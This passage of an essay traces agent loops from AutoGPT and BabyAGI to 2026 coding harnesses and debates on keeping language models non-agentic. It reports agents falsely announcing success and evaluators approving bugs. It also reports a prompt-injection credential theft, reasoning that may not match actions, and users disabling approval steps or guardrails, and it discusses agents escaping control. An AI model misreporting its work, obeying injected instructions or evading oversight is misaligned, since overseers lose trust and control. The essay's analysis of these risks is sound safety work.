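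Anthropic's solution was to have an "initializer" agent turn the one-line goal into a list of more than 200 features in the first session. The agent wrote test steps for each feature and marked them all as failing. It also set up a progress log and a history of the code. Each later session read the log, started the application to check that it still worked, and chose one failing feature. It built the feature, tried it in a web browser as a user would, and marked it as passing only if it worked. The run ended when every feature on the list was passing.

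Suppose a session gets a feature right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Without checks, the chance that all 200 features are right is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000. If a reliable test sends every failure back for another attempt, the agent needs an average of 200/0.95, or about 211, sessions to get them all right, which is only about 5% more work.

The test has to be good, though. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the test misses a fraction *m* of the failures, then the share of accepted features that are broken is

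(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.1, that is about 0.5%, or one broken feature in the finished application. The calculation also assumes that later work does not break earlier features and that the agent can eventually build every feature. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that some tasks would fail every time.

The log and the code history removed another cause of the 2023 failures by carrying the results of earlier sessions into the next one. The drawback was a fixed plan, much like BabyCatAGI's. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that listing hundreds of features in advance could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

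In 2026, Anthropic described a successor to the 2023 loops in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Anthropic had found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so it divided the work among a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. One stage, a level editor for a game, had 27 criteria.

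Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker twice, once as a single agent and once in the full scaffold. The single agent produced an editor that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a playable game after about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the single agent's cost. The single agent might also have found the fault with the same budget. One pair of runs can't settle how much of the gain came from separate evaluation and how much from the extra work.

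The evaluator was not reliable at first either. It would find a real bug, explain it away as minor, and approve the work. An engineer read its logs and rewrote its prompt several times before its judgments became reasonable. Its advantage over AutoGPT's self-criticism field was that it could open the application, click on things and see what happened.

When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. The model no longer needed its work divided into small stages, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The planner was still useful, because without it the builder attempted too little. The evaluator had become unnecessary for work the model could do reliably, but it still caught faults in harder projects. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found a recording button that switched on and off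 without recording anything.

This is some of the clearest evidence on whether the model or the scaffold caused the failures of 2023. Splitting up the work had compensated for a weakness that a better model did not have. An outside check was still useful because the better model sometimes treated unfinished features as finished.

### Planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, came closest to BabyAGI's original idea of a program that keeps creating tasks. Its researcher Wilson Lin wanted to see whether agents could build a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) that the first attempt was to have Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan and then prompt it repeatedly to "keep going". The model lost track of the work, often announced success when it was far from finished, and got stuck on details.

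Lin then tried having many equal agents share a file that recorded who was doing what. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some failed to unlock it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Lin reports that 20 agents together did only about as much work as two or three. Even with better software for sharing the file, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, because none of them was responsible for the whole browser. The whole group was in a kind of loop, working for long periods without progress.

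In the version that worked, planner agents explored the code and created tasks. Each worker took one task and finished it without coordinating with the others. A judge agent then decided whether to run another cycle, which would start fresh. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws, though Lin describes the output as almost entirely runnable.

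The number of lines shows that the agents kept going, but it is weak evidence of the browser's quality. In another, more informative project of Lin's, agents spent three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful review. In a third project, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code into a product it was about to release.

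Lin later replaced the judge and the separate cycles with a continuous system. When a worker finishes a task, it writes a note on what it did, what it found and any concerns, and the scaffold sends the note to the planner that created the task. The planner can then create more tasks. This is BabyAGI's task creation step with much better information. BabyAGI's prompts left out most earlier results, but this planner can inspect the current code, which contains all the workers' finished work.

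BabyAGI added five tasks a round to a job that needed two, but Cursor's planners were too cautious and created only a few when told to "generate many tasks." Lin got better results by asking for 20 to 100.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without it, Lin found that the number of errors stayed small and roughly constant. If agents introduce *a* errors an hour and fix a fraction *r* of the existing ones, the total settles at

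*E* = *a*/*r*.

For example, if agents introduce ten errors an hour and fix 20% of the existing ones each hour, about 50 remain at any time. Under the formula *p*^*n*, by contrast, one error ruins the job. The number of errors levels off only if agents can find them and fix them fast enough to keep them from piling up. In one later run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents got it working again within a few days. Few Vending-Bench runs had recovered from much smaller confusions.

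Better models were part of the reason. Cursor told Fortune (2026) that models could now stay coherent for much longer, and Lin found GPT-5.2 much better than Opus 4.5 at staying focused on very long jobs. But agents still sometimes drifted. A vague instruction to implement web standards led them to pursue obscure, rarely used features. The January system still needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision", and some agents ran for far too long.

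### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes using a Ralph-style loop without a planner. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked on the same code, and each chose its own next problem, usually the most obvious one. An agent claimed a problem by creating a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version control system Git forced the second to choose again. Such claims had caused persistent trouble at Cursor. They may have worked better here because each file covered one problem instead of the whole project, and because Git settled the conflicts.

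In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session, which is close to the estimated cost of one 50-step AutoGPT run in 2023.

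Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. The agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, so the tests had to be "nearly perfect". The tests also determined how well the work could be divided. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But building Linux was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

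Carlini got around this by writing a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler, to compile most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting system failed, at least one of the faults had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and further trials could narrow down the search. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. The method requires a working program that does the same job, and few people with a new idea for a program have one.

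Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This suggests that better models were the main cause of the progress, although Carlini's tests and scaffold may also have improved between attempts.

The agents eventually reached a limit. New features and fixes often broke existing ones, even after Carlini introduced stricter checks. One part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs code under 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that part. The loop had no end point, although one agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down every program of the type that was running it.

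### Work without a clear test

People told these agents what to build, often in great detail. BabyAGI's first objective, by contrast, was to start and grow a company, which comes with no specification or test suite. The evidence from 2026 on less well-defined work is much less favorable.

In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher writes that loops already work "astonishingly well" for translating code between languages, testing ways to speed it up and searching for security holes. These jobs either transform something that exists or produce results that nobody needs to keep. Ronacher finds the results poor for code that has to last. Models tend to add a small local safeguard against each failure instead of removing its cause, and a loop adds more of these safeguards in every round. The program passes its tests but becomes harder to understand.

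Ronacher does not think a loop needs a strict test, and points out that many successful loops use another model as the judge. Anthropic's evaluator partly supports this. It worked after a person had corrected its judgment several times, and it had a running application to try out. It could not hear, so it could confirm that the music program's controls worked but could not judge whether the music was any good.

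METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet models of this generation can complete a week of well-specified work. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

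## What the episode showed about keeping language models non-agentic

Some people who worried about powerful AI hoped that language models, however capable, would remain tools that answer questions, and that people would decide what to do with the answers. AutoGPT and BabyAGI showed that it took little work to turn such a tool into something that pursued a goal.

In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz described how the hope of keeping language models non-agentic would play out if it came true. Someone asks a model far more capable than any person how to build safe, efficient fusion plants, or how to make humans much smarter, and the model gives its best answer without trying to steer events toward a goal of its own. People use the answers to become more capable, and only then work out how to build more agentic systems.

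He called this Plan A and doubted that it was technically possible. A model that predicts human writing has to represent people who have goals, and he thought nobody knew whether training could lead the model to act on goals itself. Even a model without goals can be made to pursue them if someone wraps a loop around it. He wrote that the check on whether actual humans would refrain from doing this "didn't go great".

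The episode was only a limited test of whether language models can be kept non-agentic. Nakajima and Richards broke no rule by building BabyAGI and AutoGPT, and OpenAI sold API access so that people could build programs on its models. The episode shows that people built agents when no rule prohibited it, but not that such a rule would fail. Still, a rule against agent loops would have to cover programs as short as BabyAGI.

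*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on overseeing such systems, treats agency as a matter of degree and notes that scaffolding can make a model more agentic. It also says that a system's developers can include the people who build its scaffold. On these definitions, the company that trains a model cannot determine on its own how agentic the finished system will be.

### A computer that runs on English

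Twelve days after AutoGPT's release, the researcher Beren Millidge suggested why loops were so easy to add. In *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023), Millidge argued that people who wrapped code around language models had reinvented the general-purpose computer, with text in place of bits.

| Digital computer | Scaffolded language model |
|---|---|
| Processor | The model, which turns text into other text |
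| Working memory | The context window |
| Disk | The vector store |
| Memory controller | The rules for choosing which stored texts to fetch |
| Drivers for printers and other devices | Tools |
| Program | The scaffold |

An agent loop is one program that such a computer can run, but Millidge stressed that these programs need not be agents. A scaffold that summarizes a long book piece by piece is also a program. If the comparison holds, a company will find it hard to sell a general model that is useless in an agent, because a model that can answer almost any question can also answer "What is the next command?" A chipmaker would have the same trouble selling a processor that runs every program except the dangerous ones.

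Millidge likened companies such as OpenAI to chipmakers, because training a model is slow and extremely expensive, while a scaffold is cheap to write and quick to change. This suggests that anyone who wanted to prevent agents would have a better chance by controlling the few companies that supply the models than by controlling the many people who write loops.

Viewed as computers, the language models of 2023 were primitive. Millidge compared GPT-4's context window of about 8,000 tokens to the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. If about 100 tokens of output count as one operation, GPT-4 performed roughly one operation a second.

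Millidge regarded unreliability as a deeper problem than size or speed. A processor adds two numbers the same way every time, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and many poor ones. A model can also respond differently to the same prompt even with its randomness turned off. Millidge expected long chains of prompts to need something like the error-correcting codes that computers use to repair flipped bits.

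The simplest such code is repetition. Suppose a scaffold runs every step three times and takes the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Taking the majority answer from three attempts at each step would raise the success rate per step from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an error from 8% to about 70%, at three times the price. The real gain would be smaller, because three attempts by the same model at the same prompt tend to share their mistakes, and a scaffold can't take a majority vote among three different summaries. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 relied more on compilers and tests, which do not share the model's mistakes.

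The models' unreliability gave the plan to keep them non-agentic some accidental protection, because an unreliable model makes a poor agent no matter who builds the loop around it. That protection weakens as models become more reliable.

### Weak agents now or strong agents later

Mowshowitz's Plan B, if people were going to build agents anyway, was for them to start with weak models. He wanted to avoid an "agent overhang". If everyone refrains for years while models improve, the first person to add a loop will immediately have a highly capable agent, and nobody will have experience with a weaker one. If people add loops from the start, agents improve more gradually, and early mishaps can serve as "fire alarms" while there is still time to correct mistakes.

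A rough calculation shows how large an overhang could get. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every *d* months, then holding back for *T* months means that the first agents to appear can handle tasks

2^(*T*/*d*)

times as long as they could have at the start. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-year delay gives a factor of about 100.

The overhang argument assumes that models would improve at the same pace if nobody were building agents, which is doubtful. Companies got much of the improvement by training models in agent loops, and they would have had less reason to do so without a market for agents. Starting early may have made strong agents arrive less suddenly, but it may also have made them arrive sooner, which the overhang argument leaves out.

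An alarm is also useful only if people agree on what it means. Mowshowitz asked readers to say in advance what an agent would have to do to worry them. One candidate was making money, which the software executive Amjad Masad called the ultimate test of an agent. Mowshowitz thought an agent that could earn more than it cost, without a severe limit on scale, might soon compound its gains and seek other resources and power.

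He also proposed telling an agent in an online game to collect as much gold as possible and giving it some means of controlling other characters. The experiment would test whether the agent took over the game world without being told to. He warned that this would not be entirely safe with a strong agent, which might use its conversations with human players to escape the game.

Masad's warning sign did not appear in Andon Labs' trial of late 2026, in which all 15 businesses run by agents lost money. That is limited comfort, because an agent may be very valuable to its user long before it can run a business alone. Agents of the same generation could already do a week of well-specified software work for someone else.

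Weak agents can also give false reassurance. The people who laughed at ChaosGPT were right that the April 2023 program was weak, but that did not show what a later model would do with the same instructions.

### Goals that survive a change of concepts

Sarah Constantin disagreed that a loop around a language model produced an agent in the sense that mattered. According to Mowshowitz's summary of her essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, she accepted that people could in principle build a powerful goal-driven AI, that it would threaten humanity's existence, and that the threat would probably be unstoppable. But she did not expect such a system in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s.

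Constantin thought that existing systems lacked two things, one of which was causal reasoning. An agent has to work out that it must do one thing to bring about another, which requires some idea of what would happen if it acted differently. It may not be able to learn this from observation alone. A LessWrong discussion of the essay gives the example of someone who sees trees sway whenever the wind blows, and can't easily tell from that pattern whether the wind moves the trees or the trees make the wind.

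The other was a goal that stays the same when an agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, changes. Constantin gave the example of a chess program trained on only one format for recording the game. Such a program generally could not transfer its knowledge to another format, whereas a person who moves from a printed diagram to a wooden board still knows that the game is chess and still wants to win.

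Several commenters objected. One pointed out that AI systems already learn from acting in multiplayer video games, where they can easily gather evidence about the effects of their own actions. Another wrote that a vision network could read a photograph of a board and pass the position to a chess program. The reply was that this requires two AI systems and code to connect them, and that the chess program itself still can't read pictures.

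The same disagreement applies to AutoGPT, whose model had no lasting goal until the scaffold supplied one. Another commenter thought the combination of model and scaffold mattered, since individual neurons do not pursue goals in the world either.

Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and called this a key and perhaps fatal weakness. However, he expected wrappers to provide them, at least to the degree that humans have them, after years of tinkering by people across the internet. He also expected better models to understand causes without anyone deliberately adding that ability, because he could not see how a model of the world could work without them.

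Mowshowitz was most confident about the incentives. Constantin had argued that researchers were rewarded for steady progress on neural networks, so the advance she feared would have to come from a few "maverick dreamer types", and others might persuade them not to work too hard at it. Mowshowitz thought the problems might be harder than he expected, but he could not imagine that there would be no money in solving them.

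He has been proved right about the money, since AI companies have trained their models to act as agents. The evidence on goals is less clear. A scaffold can preserve the words of an objective by copying them into every prompt, but it can't make the model interpret them the same way each time. In the simulated investment fund, GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal after taking over from a model that had drifted from it. Agents at Anthropic and Cursor also worked on single software projects for weeks.

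These cases test whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure and over time. None of them required an agent to replace the concepts used to state its goal, so they don't test Constantin's harder condition. It is also too early to judge her forecast, which runs through the 2030s.

Another of her ideas, as Mowshowitz describes it, is that people spend much of their time following familiar scripts and only sometimes stop to model a situation and look for something new. He thought AutoGPT-style agents might automate the scripted activity, which includes a large share of paid work, without being capable of real surprises. The later results fit this idea quite well. In METR's tests of November 2026, models completed long, well-specified tasks but did badly at designing useful new tests of AI systems.

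### Plans that people can read

Seth Herd found AutoGPT alarming but also saw an advantage in it. The last of the ten points in Herd's post, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, is that important parts of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people actually intend) might be easier than most researchers had thought. An agent like AutoGPT receives its goal and reasons about it in English, so a person can change the goal by editing a sentence and can read the reasoning for signs of trouble.

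*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues for a similar position at greater length. In ordinary deep learning, developers encode a goal in a mathematical function and train a network to achieve it, which raises several of the standard worries about alignment. The paper argues that language agents help with these worries and should be a research priority.

Herd acknowledged that giving agents goals written in English leaves some problems unsolved. Someone can choose a bad goal, and Herd was horrified by a suggestion to give agents the top-level goal of "reducing suffering", which an agent could achieve by leaving nobody alive to suffer. An agent can also misinterpret a good goal or lose it among its subtasks. And if developers keep training the model as it works, its behavior can change while the written goal stays the same.

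*Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns*, a post from June 2023, argued that optimism about agents that work in natural language might be premature, because people and models may understand the same phrase differently. It also argued that the modular design of these agents makes it easier for them to modify themselves, which makes their text harder to interpret. One commenter suggested that a difference in how humans and models read a phrase could become a "seed of deception".

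In the marathon run, the model's command did not always match its stated plan. Training on whole tasks gives a stronger reason to doubt a model's stated reasoning, because in its simple form it rewards only the score of an attempt. The model will tend to keep reasoning in clear English where that helps it score, but the reward gives it no reason to do so if shorter or less candid text works equally well.

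Herd later said that agents had improved more slowly than the post predicted, partly because they struggled to read web pages until they could process images, and partly because models needed special training to reason well step by step. That training made agents more capable, but it also gives developers less reason to assume that a model's written reasoning resembles a person's.

Readable plans help only if someone has access to them. Herd expected that anyone would be able to start an agent, and concluded in 2023 that preventing hostile ones would ultimately require very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. Few people would accept such monitoring, and it would be useless against an agent whose text did not reveal what it was doing.

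### Bengio's non-agentic scientist

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought it was still worth trying to keep language models non-agentic. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, from May 2023, he wrote that language models had little or no agency but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT". He thought that a ban on giving autonomy and agency to powerful systems, such as those beyond GPT-4's abilities, would be a good start, and that it would need both national laws and international agreements.

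Bengio's *AI Scientists*, an essay he first published that month and later revised, describes an alternative. One neural network, the AI Scientist, would read everything available and propose theories to explain it, in proportion to their probability given the data, P(theory | data). A second network would learn from the first to answer questions, estimating P(answer | question, data).

In the revised text, Bengio called the second network the AI Agent because it could be asked how to achieve a goal. If the question also included measurements of the current situation, the answer could be the next action to take. Bengio thus accepted what AutoGPT had demonstrated, that repeatedly asking such questions and carrying out the answers creates an agent. He considered the first network the safest kind of AI because it only wrote theories, had no goal, and could not answer such questions directly.

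*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a research plan. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that combines a model of the world with a part that answers questions, and several ways to stop this system from developing goals. One is to keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the real world, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. Another is to allow no persistent recurrence inside or outside the system.

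An agent loop is that kind of external recurrence, since it feeds each result into the next request. The developers can leave such a loop out of their own system, but a customer can write one. For agents that people build despite the risks, Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit that people had set.

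The estimate would average over all the theories that fit the data:

P(harm | action, data) = Σᵢ P(harm | action, theoryᵢ) · P(theoryᵢ | data).

Suppose one theory has a 95% probability of being correct and implies a 0.1% risk of harm from an action, while a rival theory has a 5% probability and implies a 40% risk. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so the guardrail would block the action if its limit were 1%, even though the more probable theory implies little risk. Bengio worried that ordinary models might implicitly rely on a single theory and so miss such a risk.

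However, the limit applies to each action separately, and agents take many actions. If each of 50 actions carries an independent 0.1% risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. For a long run, the limit on each action would have to be much stricter than the risk people will accept for the whole run.

The guardrail also works only where someone installs it. A company that hosts a model could check every command before a customer's agent ran it, but a person running a downloaded model could skip the check, just as AutoGPT's users could turn off the approval step. Bengio acknowledged that a safe design would not stop others from building unsafe systems, and called this mainly a political and legal problem.

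*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on the Scientist AI, separates the component that must stay honest and non-agentic from whatever acts. Agency can go into a wrapper of explicit, audited scaffold code, while the model inside remains indifferent to the consequences of its predictions. The scaffold may search databases or run other tools if this improves the answer to the current question and does not train the model to steer events. The paper leaves the design of a full agent for later work.

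This arrangement resembles AutoGPT's in that the goal is in the scaffold and the model answers the scaffold's prompts. It is meant to rule out goals hidden inside the model, which is a real gain if it works, but it does not prevent a user from openly giving the scaffold a bad goal. ChaosGPT's goals were visible on the screen, and an honest predictor in the same loop might have given its user better answers about how to achieve them.

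An honest answer could also lead someone to build an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. A person would still have to carry out those steps, but people who want the cure would have a strong reason to.

Plan A would also be hard to maintain if agents learn more. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, argues that agency is a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because the ability to act helped living things learn and solve problems. Bengio and colleagues argue that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments do not require human-like agency. Recent progress in software supports the working paper, since models improved by trying things and seeing the results. That progress is weaker evidence about science, where a system can learn a lot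 from experiments people have already done.

### How Mowshowitz's predictions turned out

*On AutoGPT* ends with a long list of predictions. Mowshowitz apologized for dating few of them and expected many to look silly by the end of May. Several can now be scored.

| Prediction in April 2023 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay severely limited in the short term, with no string of major accomplishments or incidents | AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered about 5% of GAIA's questions that November | Right |
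| The first successful agents are less general, less automatic and more bounded | AutoGPT's developers moved to workflows that users assemble from blocks | Mostly right |
| Important economic effects start in about a year if a model like GPT-4.5 takes long to arrive | Loops that built large pieces of software came in 2025 | Too early |
| Agents perform much better with the next generation of models | GPT-5 completed half of the tasks that take people over two hours | Right |
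| Prompt injection becomes a major problem | Instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal credentials | Right |
| By the end of 2023, agents run loose on the internet and nobody can control them or shut them down | No such agent came to light | Wrong |

One correct prediction, that AutoGPT would stay limited for a while, was easy to make after watching it run for an hour. The prediction about the next generation of models was riskier, because the loop itself might have been the problem. It also took longer to come true than "next generation" suggests. GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025, and by then training methods and scaffolds had changed as well.

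Mowshowitz overestimated how quickly tinkering would improve the agents. He predicted that they would get much better in the two weeks after mid-April, even without better models. Seven months later, AutoGPT scored barely higher than GPT-4 alone on the GAIA benchmark. *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports that by the time of writing scaffolding had not brought rapid gains, which some had thought might even lead to human-level AI.

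The failed prediction has the firmest date, though its wording leaves some room for argument. Anyone in 2023 could have started a loop on a rented server and walked away, but it would have stopped when the money ran out or when the server's owner or the model's supplier closed the account. To be beyond anyone's control, an agent would have needed to earn enough to cover its costs, copy itself to new machines, and use a model that no company could switch off. METR's agents that year completed only the easier of 12 tasks chosen with such abilities in mind.

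This was a mixed result for Plan B. Mowshowitz had expected attentive observers to learn from loose agents that nobody had a good way to shut down the next generation. The agents of 2023 were too weak to get loose, so nobody got any practice in stopping one that had.

### What the weakness of the 2023 agents leaves open

AutoGPT and BabyAGI refuted the claim that a model without goals will remain only a tool once other people can use it. One working loop was enough to do that, and it did not have to work well. Individuals built both programs without the resources of an AI company.

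The episode provides almost no evidence about models that develop their own goals, because a person gave each program its goal. The programs were also too weak to show what a competent agent would do with a well-meant but careless instruction.

In 2023, putting a loop around an excellent question-answering model did not make an excellent agent. GPT-4 did well on a bar exam but badly on GAIA's longer questions when it ran inside AutoGPT. Supporters of Plan A could take some comfort from this, because a model that has never practiced acting may make a poor agent however many people build loops around it.

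However, more accurate answers help even if no one has trained the model to be an agent, because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly raises the chance of finishing a long job. If this effect is the main one, the lack of agent training will stop being reassuring as models improve.

The progress since 2023 can't show how much leaving out training on agent tasks would limit a model's use in agents, because developers improved single answers, trained models on whole tasks and rebuilt their scaffolds during the same years. A better test would compare a recent model from before its training on agent tasks with the finished version, running both in the same simple loop. If the two did about equally well, leaving out the training would do little to stop people from turning the model into an agent with a wrapper. If the earlier version did much worse, a company could make its model far less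 useful for building agents by leaving out the training, although anyone able to download the model could try to add it.
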